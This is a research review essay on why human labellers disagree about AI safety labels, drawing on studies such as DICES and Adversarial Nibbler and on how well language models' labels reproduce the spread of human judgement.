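If reconciling coders' readings can discard information, reconciling safety labels might too, depending on why the labellers disagreed. A majority vote can overrule a misplaced click without losing information, but it can also overrule the only labeller who recognised a slur, whose reading a safety dataset needs.

### Four sources of disagreement

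Two people may label an item differently because one made a mistake, the text is ambiguous, the policy is unclear, or their values or experience differ.

| Source | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A tired worker marks instructions for a pipe bomb "safe" | The worker changes the label on a second look, answers unusually fast or gives every item the same label |
| Ambiguous text | "William is such a Cheesehead!" is friendly to some readers and insulting to others | Readers paraphrase the text differently, and their labels converge once they know who is speaking and where |
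| Unclear policy | A user makes a hateful remark and the chatbot changes the subject, a case the policy does not cover | Labellers cite different rules or read one rule differently, and their labels converge once someone rewrites it |
| Differing values or experience | A joke about a religious group offends its members and amuses other people | Labellers agree on what the text and the policy mean, repeat their answers later and still differ about the harm |

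*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "Cheesehead" to illustrate ambiguity. An American may read it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may know it as an insult from the Second World War. Both readings are reasonable, and Guerdan and colleagues argue that a test should accept an answer based on either. They distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, in which a task doesn't make clear where to draw the line.

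Unclear policy is the hardest source of disagreement to isolate. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline they applied to each item, which would at least show when two people had used different rules. Rewriting the rule is a less reliable test. If a company declares that changing the subject is safe, labels will converge even if half the labellers still think it harmful, and a difference in values will be mistaken for confusion about the wording. To tell the two apart, the company would also have to ask the labellers what they think. In some cases nobody can clarify the wording without taking sides. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that asks a model to encourage "a sense of brotherhood", which can't be made precise without deciding whose idea of brotherhood counts.

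### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset makers should decide in advance whether labellers will all apply one written rule, whatever they think of it (prescriptive labelling), or each report their own view (descriptive labelling). A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

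Under a prescriptive rule, two different labels for one item mean that either someone misapplied the rule or the rule was inadequate, and the dataset maker can retrain the labeller or revise the rule. In descriptive labelling, which asks people for their own opinions, both labels may be correct. A low agreement score may then reflect real differences of opinion or carelessness, and the score can't show which.

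Prescriptive labelling still involves the values of whoever wrote the rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice of rule can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. They also see an advantage in writing the rule down, since outsiders can then read and challenge it.

They tested the difference by randomly splitting 60 people into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and said whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition to guide them. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement on the same scale as alpha.

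| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Members of the control group, who had only a short definition, agreed with each other no more than members of the descriptive group did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. The control group apparently fell back on their own opinions. A dataset maker who supplies a sentence or two of policy may therefore believe the labels are prescriptive when they are largely descriptive.

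### What DICES found about race, gender and age

DICES, which the first section used as an example, is the most closely studied collection of repeated safety labels. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of race and age, and everyone labelled the chatbot's last answer in every conversation. They then removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. (Counts vary in later work. Oesterling and colleagues used all 123, and Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, report 112.)

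It is unclear whether the labels are prescriptive or descriptive. Aroyo and colleagues treat them as opinions about safety, yet some of the 16 questions ask whether the chatbot broke a policy, for instance by promoting a brand. A single "yes" to any of the 16 makes the overall label "unsafe", so even rare mistakes can change many labels. Someone who wrongly answered "yes" to a random 1% of the questions would label about 15% of safe conversations unsafe.

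Safety experts at Google also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd majority's in 34% of cases. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts write the guidelines for such work, so they may have applied rules that the crowd did not know or accept.

Groups of labellers can disagree widely about the same conversation. In one example, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black labellers called this unsafe, against 36% of the 25 White labellers. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. But they chose this conversation as an illustration,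 so it is weak evidence about the other 349 conversations.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divided the level of agreement within a group by the level of agreement between its members and everyone else, across the whole set. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group shares a distinct view. If the ratio is below 1, members agree more with outsiders than with one another. To test whether the results could be due to chance, they shuffled the labellers' demographic details many times and recalculated the scores.

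Neither age nor gender had a significant effect alone. The ratios for the three age groups ran from 0.97 to 1.05, and those for women and men were 0.92 and 1.07. Among racial groups, only Latine (Latino or Latina) labellers had a significant ratio. Combining race and gender produced larger differences:

| Group | People | Agreement within the group (alpha) | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
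| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Latine people | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one overall. Their ratio was the only one that remained significant after Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but it is based on nine people. A majority vote among the nine Asian women would poorly represent their individual views.

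Homan and colleagues pooled these labels with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 people and 1,340 conversations. Their statistical models account for some people being stricter than others and some conversations being worse. Again, race and gender had little effect separately. The models put the chance of a gender difference at 89%, but the chance of a large one at only 38%. The effects were clearer when race and gender were combined. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White labellers to do so.

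Labels also varied with the severity of the conversation. The estimated chance of an "unsafe" label rose from 20% for conversations that experts rated benign to 53% for those they rated extreme among Indigenous labellers, but by only 11 percentage points among White labellers. There were ten Indigenous labellers. Indigenous labellers without a college education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White labellers to call content unsafe, but the credible range of 0.79 to 15.71 includes no difference.

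The evidence on age is inconsistent. Homan and colleagues report a strong effect, about 35% fewer "safe" labels with each step up in age group, but elsewhere in the same paper they write that younger people were more likely to choose "unsafe". The DICES analysis by Prabhakaran and colleagues found no age effect, so the direction of any age effect remains unresolved.

### What labellers wrote in their own words

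Demographic comparisons show who disagrees, but not what they were thinking. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied labellers' comments on Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts designed to make image generators produce harmful pictures. They recruited 637 people of varied ethnicity, gender and age to judge 1,000 pairs of prompts and images. Labellers rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, and chose reasons from a list that included bias, violence and sexual content. They also left 5,372 optional comments in their own words, which the team studied using Braun and Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis.

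Many comments did not fit the categories. Fear was the emotion people mentioned most, in 233 comments, and many of these were about images that were not labelled harmful. One person found an ambiguous image of red paint "scary without knowing it is paint". Others objected to distorted faces, which developers usually treat as a quality problem rather than a safety problem. One labeller took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another thought a different distorted face was harmless.

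People also judged the prompt, although the instructions were to concentrate on the image. Some wrote that a racist prompt had produced a harmless image. A single "harmful" or "harmless" label can't record that opinion, and two people who hold it may choose opposite labels.

Labellers may also disagree because they are thinking of different victims when a task asks only about "harm". On a scale from 0 to 4, White labellers gave an average of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while Black labellers gave 1.09 and 1.23. Specifying who might be harmed could fix this part of the disagreement.

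The difference between women's and men's ratings stayed almost the same after Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual and gender-related images, which suggests that labellers were not simply reacting to pictures of their own group. The targeted group is also not always the most easily offended. In one case involving a racial slur against Black people, every Black labeller called the image safe and every other labeller called it unsafe.

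A few labellers wrote a disproportionate share of the comments. A third of the labellers wrote none, and the 90 who commented on more than 20 images must have written at least a third of the total. The comments show that labellers had reasons the categories didn't cover, but not how common each reason was.

### Inferring each labeller's policy

Asking every labeller for their reasons is expensive, and people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues (2026) try to infer the reasons from the labels instead. Their method assumes that each labeller follows an implicit safety policy, and fits a simple model of that policy to the person's past labels.

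An LLM first lists features that might matter for safety, such as "ammunition" or "the chatbot asks a follow-up question". Software then records which features each conversation contains, and an algorithm looks for combinations of features that predict when a given labeller will say "unsafe". A rule might predict "unsafe" if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. If no rule applies, the prediction is "safe". Because every labeller's rules use the same list of features, researchers can compare them directly.

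For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some people's rules depended on what the user had said, even when the chatbot answered safely. The researchers call this an operational failure, because the task was to judge the chatbot's answer. Other people objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts' labels treated both as safe, but the policy was unclear, so the researchers classify these disagreements as policy ambiguity. To look for differing values, they compared the rules of different demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot answered warmly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, and older labellers were more likely to accept it.

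The method finds the patterns, but the researchers decide which source of disagreement each pattern belongs to. Labellers of Adversarial Nibbler also judged the prompt, contrary to their instructions, and Wang and colleagues treated that as reasoning the task had failed to capture. Someone who labels a whole conversation unsafe may have misread the instructions or may disagree with them, and the method would fit the same rule in either case. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what people disagree about but not why.

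Most of the validation used LLMs as labellers. For five of them, the fitted models predicted 71% to 83% of labels correctly on new items, depending on the dataset and the type of model, so the "over 80%" in the paper's abstract describes only the better results. In a controlled test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. They also edited texts to remove the features that had supposedly triggered an "unsafe" label, and the LLM's new label matched the prediction in most cases. These are reasonable tests of whether the method can recover a consistent policy, but people may be less consistent, and the DICES analysis includes the 19 labellers whom the dataset's makers had removed for poor work.

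The comparison with experts is also one-sided, because it is used only to find reasons a labeller had for saying "unsafe" that the experts lacked. But when the DICES majority and the experts differed, the experts usually said "unsafe" and the majority did not.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Labellers sometimes hold different values, but most of their disagreement may come from unclear instructions or carelessness. In the hate speech experiment, detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, so better instructions might remove much of the disagreement in datasets where they are thin. But the guidelines may just as easily have led labellers to set their opinions aside, so the result doesn't show that they had agreed all along. Carelessness is also common, and DICES removed 15% of its labellers for it.

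Demographic groups also explain less of the disagreement than the reported differences between them suggest. The most cohesive group in the DICES table, Latine women, had an alpha of only 0.238, far below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. Movva and colleagues measured how closely each person's labels matched GPT-4's and found that this often varied as much among people of the same race and gender as across the whole pool. The standard deviation was 0.107 for the whole pool and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups. A dataset maker who recruited one person from each group would learn little about what the groups think.

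Movva and colleagues randomly split the labellers into two halves of about 56 people and found that the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. The share of people who object to a conversation is therefore stable, and a new group of similar people would produce nearly the same soft labels. Individuals agree much less. By the standard formula for pooled ratings, a correlation of 0.95 between halves of that size implies a correlation of only about 0.25 between two individuals. The remaining variation could come from slips or from settled personal views. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help to distinguish these, but each person in DICES labelled each conversation only once.

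### Noise, signal or valuable in itself

Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for differences between people's labels that are not mere mistakes. According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank's (2025) position paper, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, early developers of language software assumed one correct answer and treated this variation as noise. Later researchers used it as a signal that could improve a model's performance. Xu and colleagues want researchers to treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it expresses the plurality of human values.

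The last two attitudes lead to different decisions when variation brings no practical benefit. If a filter trained on individual labels works no better than one trained on majority votes, a developer who values variation as a signal could discard the individual labels, but one who values it in itself would have to keep them. Xu and colleagues accept that some settings need a single decision, and point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

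Zhang and colleagues found evidence against treating disagreement as noise in two datasets where people compared chatbot answers. Labellers disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the researchers attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. The labels recorded general preferences, many of them about style, so the share of disagreements due to error could be quite different for safety labels.

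Even if error is rare, only some of the remaining disagreement is worth preserving for its own sake. Disagreement over "Cheesehead" is useful because it reveals a second meaning, and disagreement over an unclear rule helps whoever has to rewrite it. In both cases, nothing is lost if better information removes the disagreement. Only differences in values or experience express the pluralism that Xu and colleagues want to protect, and preserving those differences also requires knowing whose values or experience they reflect. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, warn against mistaking variation for faithful representation. A dataset can contain plenty of disagreement and still leave out the people its users most need to hear from.

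In an appendix, Xu and colleagues concede that researchers can't yet reliably separate legitimate variation from error, and that labellers' written reasons help but don't solve the problem. This is a bigger problem for their position than for the one they reject, because a developer who keeps all variation for its own sake will also keep the errors.

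## One model in place of many labellers

When one model replaces many labellers, each item gets a single label, so the finished dataset shows neither a spread of labels nor any difference between groups. Researchers have asked whether a model's scores, stated percentages or repeated answers still contain information about how people would have disagreed. If they do, a dataset maker could avoid paying many labellers and still find out which items are contested.

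Most of the research examines spread in this sense. Some of it tests whether models' labels agree more with those of particular groups, and a little is relevant to mistakes that several datasets might share. It can't show whether people's labels move towards a model's, because the people in these studies labelled without seeing any suggested labels.

### Matching the average labeller

Movva and colleagues made an early comparison on safety data in 2024. They asked five models to rate the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe), then correlated each model's ratings with the share of people who had called each conversation unsafe. GPT-4 did best when it analysed a conversation before rating it. When the researchers reduced its ratings to "safe" or "unsafe", the choice that people had faced, the correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median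 labeller. GPT-4 beat about four in five labellers.

Individuals score badly on this test because they differ from one another, so outscoring four in five of them does not make GPT-4 a better judge of safety. The ratings of two DICES labellers correlate at only about 0.25, as calculated in the previous section. By the standard formula, one such person should correlate with the average of a large group at about the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, which is almost exactly the median that Movva and colleagues found. The average of three random people should reach 0.71, and it reached 0.72. GPT-4's score falls between those expected for one person and for the average of two.

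A high correlation with the average is also no evidence that a model captures the spread of opinion. For a yes-or-no label, the exact share of people who object would show how divided they were, but correlation doesn't require exact shares. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so a model could put the share at 30% for a conversation that 60% of people reject and still correlate perfectly. The ratings behind the 0.59 were plain verdicts with no spread. In the first section's invented example, the model's four verdicts correlate with the human shares at 0.91, although they leave out the four people in ten who thought the joke was safe.

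Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, explain why a model can beat individual people at this task. They treat the task as estimating the share of a group that would object to a text. Suppose 60% of a group would object to the joke. One member chosen at random answers either 1 or 0, and the average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging four members' answers reduces it to 0.06. A model that answers 0.35 every time has a squared error of 0.0625, so it does about as well as four members even though it is wrong by 25 percentage points.

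Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, each judged by at least 50 members of the group in question. A GPT model's single estimate of how women would judge a comment was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women. The model had an advantage because it gave nearly the same answer every time. That consistency makes a model a good substitute for a small sample when only the average matters, but it also removes the variation in opinion within the group. Amin and colleagues accept that recovering this full range of opinion is harder than estimating the average. They still see a need for people when the group is small or rarely represented, or when its members' participation matters in itself.

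GPT-4 called 27 DICES conversations safe that most labellers called unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given harmless-sounding advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. GPT-4 also called 21 conversations unsafe that most labellers called safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased remark, such as a flattering stereotype, or had answered a hateful user neutrally. Any company that replaced these labellers with GPT-4 would have got a dataset more lenient about advice and stricter about stereotypes. Different instructions might have reduced the gap, but Movva and colleagues did not test this systematically.

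The results don't show whether GPT-4 agrees more with some demographic groups than with others. None of the ten combinations of race and gender matched GPT-4 significantly better or worse than random sets of labellers of the same size. But the random sets varied so much that this test could have missed a considerable bias. For Latina women, any correlation from 0.44 to 0.64 was compatible with chance.

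In a separate test, Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe. They compared White labellers with Black, Asian and Latino labellers in turn, and the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual differences was close to zero each time. Averages from groups of about 25 people are noisy, so even perfect predictions would have produced a correlation well below 1. Still, the results gave no evidence that GPT-4 could predict which conversations would divide the groups.

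### Predicting how far people disagree

A more direct test is to have a model predict how much people will disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using five datasets on hate speech, the helpfulness of chatbot answers and the emotions in online comments. None of the datasets records whether a chatbot's answer was safe, though hate speech is a closely related subject. Each model received the original guidelines and a reminder that people might disagree because of their culture and background. It then estimated the percentage of people who would choose a given label.

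Ni and colleagues scored the estimates in two ways. In the invented example, variance is the share of "unsafe" votes multiplied by the share of "safe" votes, so it is largest when people split evenly.

| Conversation | People who say "unsafe" | Model's estimate | Variance among people | Variance implied by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 100% | 99% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Insulin | 90% | 97% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
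| Joke | 60% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Knife | 10% | 3% | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The first score is the correlation between the last two columns, which is over 0.98 here because the model correctly identified the joke as the most divisive item. The second is the average gap between the estimates and the true shares. It is 11 percentage points overall, and the gap for the joke alone is 30. A model can therefore identify the most divisive item and still greatly underestimate how many people will dissent.

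Real models did much worse than this on the first score. For random hate speech posts, the correlation averaged about 0.36 across five model sizes, and for people's preferences between chatbot answers it was below 0.2. The best single results were 0.46 for hate speech and 0.23 for preferences.

From each dataset, Ni and colleagues also picked 200 items on which at least a third of the labellers had dissented. The models' estimates for these items were wrong by an average of 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the method. Always answering 50% would have given an error of at most 17 points. The comparison is a little unfair because the models were not told that these items were contested, but a typical model probably overestimated how much the labellers agreed.

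Training for reasoning made models worse at estimating how people split on contested items. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Ni and colleagues compared the DeepSeek-R1 family of reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of matched comparisons, while results on random items were mixed. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their estimates for contested items in 70% of comparisons, so long deliberation itself was probably not the cause.

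To find out why, the researchers read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary model's response took people's different backgrounds into account. Amin and colleagues report a similar effect in their experiments, where reasoning led models to apply a standard of toxicity instead of estimating what a group would think. This could be an advantage for prescriptive labelling, in which everyone is supposed to apply one rule, but it is a handicap when the aim is to learn how opinions differ.

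One way to get several labels from one model is to run it repeatedly with some randomness and count its answers. Ni and colleagues found that asking the model directly what percentage of people would choose each label predicted human disagreement better in more than 90% of comparisons, although counting repeated answers was better at finding the majority label. A developer who uses repeated runs to make labels more accurate may therefore see less of the disagreement.

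Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, ran four models 40 times on each of 2,000 online comments. The variety in a model's answers correlated with the variety in people's at only 0.20 to 0.24. A far smaller model trained on human emotion labels reached 0.47. The four models followed people's judgements well for gratitude, which writers usually express in plain words, and badly for approval, which readers often have to infer. If safety labels behave the same way, models should predict disputes over explicit slurs better than disputes over veiled threats, but this study included no safety labels.

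Training on human labels did not always help. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, a small model trained on them reached a correlation of 0.55 for hate speech, higher than any of the large models, but only 0.02 for chatbot preferences. The method also requires thousands of items that several people have already labelled, and replacing labellers with a model is meant to avoid that expense.

### Variation that doesn't match people's

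Models can give widely varied answers without varying in the way human labellers do. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, a labeller might decide whether "a man is playing a guitar on stage" implies that he has an audience. They gave models the instructions that human labellers had received and treated each answer as coming from a separate participant. To get variety, they changed the models' settings, used different sizes of the same model and pooled different models.

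The pooled answers could resemble the human ones in their overall distribution, but the models made distinctive judgements and disagreed in patterns of their own. This can happen even when the totals match. Suppose that six people in ten call each of two jokes unsafe, and that they are the same six both times because they dislike jokes about religion. Ten model answers could also split six to four on each joke, but with a different set of six each time. Both soft labels would be right, but the model answers would not show that the people who object to one joke also object to the other.

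Kulmizev and colleagues also found that models wrote longer explanations than people did, with much less variety of style. The reasons may not have been less varied, since two people may give the same reason in very different words. But labellers' comments on Adversarial Nibbler included reasons that its categories had missed, and a dataset maker who wants such comments from models should not assume that longer ones give more varied reasons. Language inference also depends less on people's values than safety labelling does, so the finding may not apply directly to safety.

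*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) studied material closer to safety, using four datasets of online posts that people had rated on scales of hate speech, offensiveness, violence or unacceptability. It tested two Qwen and two Llama models, all small (1 to 8 billion parameters). The paper calls a model's rating a "ghost prediction" if no human labeller gave that rating to the post. For example, if six people rate a post 0, 1 or 2 for violence and the model rates it 4, the model's rating is a ghost prediction, and it is also outside the range of the human ratings.

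The number of ghost predictions is hard to interpret because it depends on how many people rated each post. In the offensiveness dataset, about 32 people rated each post and together used 92% of the rating options on average, so a model that guessed at random would produce a ghost only 8% of the time. The other datasets have about six raters per post, who used between 35% and 58% of the options, so random guesses would be ghosts 42% to 65% of the time. All four models produced the fewest ghosts on the offensiveness data, as the larger number of raters alone would lead one to expect.

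The models' confidence is more informative, since they were generally less certain about posts that divided people, though the link was weak in some datasets. The smaller models were more confident overall, but the larger ones were more confident in their ghost predictions. This is a problem for any system that sends uncertain labels to a person for review, because a larger model's ghost predictions would be among the labels less likely to be reviewed.

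Lai and colleagues also conclude that the models' scores differ systematically from those of young men from sub-Saharan Africa, and suspect that the models' training text is the cause. If they were right, models from different companies would share a bias, and their mistakes would recur across datasets. But the evidence is weak. They summarised the scores of each model and each person in three numbers and checked which people were in the quarter closest to the model. About 21% or 22% of the 169 young men were, compared with the 25% expected if the group made no difference. Chance alone would often produce a gap of that size in a group this small.

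The four models gave almost identical figures, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign of a common cause. But they compared every model with the same people, so the four results are not independent. The pattern also appeared only when they built the models' profiles from the other three datasets. When they built the profiles from the offensiveness data itself, the closest group differed between models, and 27% of the young men were close to the larger Llama model.

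Models' labels can also vary for reasons that have little to do with the text, such as the layout of the task, and this variation is not evidence that people disagree. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares how much the share of tweets that people and models label as hate speech or offensive language changes with the design of the task. Across five versions given to people, the standard deviation of that share was 2.7 percentage points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language. Across six versions given to models, it was 5.1 and 4.6. Asking about both categories together lowered people's rate of "offensive" labels by 6 points and raised the models' rate by almost 3. The two sets of versions differed, so the sizes of these effects are only roughly comparable.

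### The same texts divide people and models

The most detailed contrary evidence comes from political science. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a text was an example of negative campaigning or treated climate change as a security threat. For each study, 13 models and the three authors, all doctoral students in political science, applied the same codebook to 100 texts. The authors did not train together or discuss hard cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

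The table separates the seven studies on which the three coders agreed more from the seven on which they agreed less. Disagreement among the models is the chance that two models, drawn at random with replacement, gave a text different labels. It can range from 0 to 0.5.

| Measure | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
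| Alpha between each model and the coders (without the oldest model) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Disagreement among models when the coders were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when the coders were split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

All the models except the oldest agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. The models also disagreed about three times as often on texts that the coders had disagreed on. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the texts or the rules were ambiguous, and that a model is not necessarily wrong when its label differs from a person's.

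However, the models disagreed less than people did. A score of 0.25 corresponds roughly to two of the 13 models dissenting. Three human coders can split only two to one, so a third of them dissented on these texts. Selection explains part of the gap, because choosing texts on which three people happened to split exaggerates how divided a larger group would be. The result is good evidence that disagreement among models identifies difficult texts, but weaker evidence that it measures how difficult people find them.

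Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one unclear codebook, adding definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. Alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between the coders and most of the recent models also rose. Two weaker models did worse with the longer instructions. Much of the disagreement on this task therefore came from the unclear codebook.

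Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts where the models agreed least. Each of 165 workers labelled 20 texts from one study, 10 on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. The workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did, which matters for safety datasets because crowd workers have supplied many of the labels in them.

The human benchmark was weak on one task, identifying emotive language, where the coders' alpha was slightly below zero, so matching their agreement there means little. The coders also had similar academic training, and a more varied group might have disagreed about other texts. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, had helped draft the codebooks, which might have made them easier for models to follow. However, the main findings held for three studies with detailed original codebooks.

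Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should review. For texts that remain ambiguous, they propose reporting a range. If 50 of a company's 1,000 chatbot answers were clearly unsafe and 30 were ambiguous, the company would report that between 5% and 8% were unsafe, counting the ambiguous answers as safe for the lower figure and unsafe for the higher one. Readers can see the uncertainty from such a range, but not whose judgements it reflects.

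### Whether models side with one group

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) looked for demographic bias on a larger scale. The researchers used two datasets on toxic comments, one on offensive comments and one on impolite emails, all with information about their labellers. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled each text with three different prompts, which gave 75,223 model labels. The researchers calculated how likely a model was to agree with men and others, with White and non-White people, and with people with and without a college education.

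The differences were small, with estimated probabilities of agreement from 0.46 to 0.55, and they did not consistently favour the same groups. The models agreed more with White labellers about offensive comments and emails, but more with non-White labellers in the toxicity dataset that recorded race. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt also affected the results. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use models to label data.

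This is reasonable evidence against the fear that models simply reproduce the majority group's opinions, but the categories were broad enough to hide some differences. The offensiveness labels come from POPQUORN, a dataset described in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023). On its five-point scale, Black labellers gave ratings about 0.3 points higher than White labellers, and Hispanic labellers gave ratings about 0.3 points lower, after adjustment for age and gender. Brown and colleagues combined Black and Hispanic labellers as "non-White", so their figure could hide a model that was too lenient for one group and too strict for the other. They also did not examine age, although labellers aged 60 to 64 gave higher ratings than the youngest labellers.

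A model can also agree equally with two groups without preserving the difference between them. Suppose that one group finds a joke about its religion unsafe and a joke about football safe, while another group thinks the reverse. A model that calls both jokes unsafe agrees with each group exactly half the time. It is perfectly fair by this measure, but its labels don't show that the groups disagree about both jokes. Brown and colleagues tested whether models agree more with one group than another, not whether replacing human labellers with a model removes group differences.

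The best predictor of a mismatch between a model and a labeller was disagreement among the labellers. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models find the same texts difficult, but they recognise that some of the effect is automatic. When ten labellers split six to four, a single label from the model can match at most six of them. The disagreement among models in the political science study is better evidence of shared difficulty, because the models could have agreed on every text that divided people.

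### A blind comparison of coding by people and models

Every comparison so far has used human labels as the standard. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) asked an expert to judge the human labels as well as the models'. Three people and five models coded 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had exchanged with an AI system, using a codebook of 72 codes. A message could have several codes, so the researchers measured overlap as the number of codes two coders shared divided by the number that either had used. The average overlap was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models.

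The models were clearly worse when judged by agreement alone. An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. But in the 515 comparisons between a person and a model that ended in a clear preference, the researcher chose the person's codes 265 times and the model's 250 times, a difference easily explained by chance. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%.

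The three human coders had written the codebook's definitions and held three rounds of discussion to align their coding, while the models had only the written definitions. Halpin's stricter test of agreement requires coders who had no part in writing the codebook, a condition the models came closer to meeting than the people did. Some of the gap between 0.52 and 0.30 may therefore reflect what the human coders had learned from one another and never wrote down.

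The expert thought the human coders had learned to apply some codes incorrectly. The coders agreed fairly well on when a message was about developing language and reading skills, with an overlap of 0.48. But when only one of two code sets included that code, the expert approved of it 61% of the time if a model had applied it and 30% if a person had. The coders had apparently learned to use the code too sparingly. This fits the reflexive researchers' third argument, that shared training can produce agreement without accuracy. Replacing a human team with a model therefore doesn't always lose many independent readings, since the team's training may already have removed many of them.

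People did better on other codes. For the code marking whether a teacher was adapting support to pupils at different levels, the expert approved of 86% of people's contested uses and 27% of the models'. Such codes depend on an intention that the teacher does not state. In all, the researchers judged that 12 codes were better left to models and 15 needed people.

These results rest on one expert and a median of only 18 contested comparisons per code. Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the coders. A reflexive researcher would add that the expert supplied one more interpretation, not the correct answer. Even so, the study shows that a model's low agreement with people can have causes other than poor coding by the model. Its data are about teaching, though, where a disputed code rarely involves anyone's dignity or safety.

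### Finding contested items without knowing who contests them

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they use different measures. Nakamura and colleagues compared averages, and found much more disagreement among models on texts that divided people than on texts that did not. Ni and colleagues tested predictions item by item, and a correlation of 0.36 means that the models accounted for about 13% of the variation in how divided people were. A correlation of that size can produce a clear gap between two group averages even when the predictions for many individual items are wrong. Nakamura and colleagues also had 13 models to compare, while Ni and colleagues mostly relied on one model's estimate at a time.

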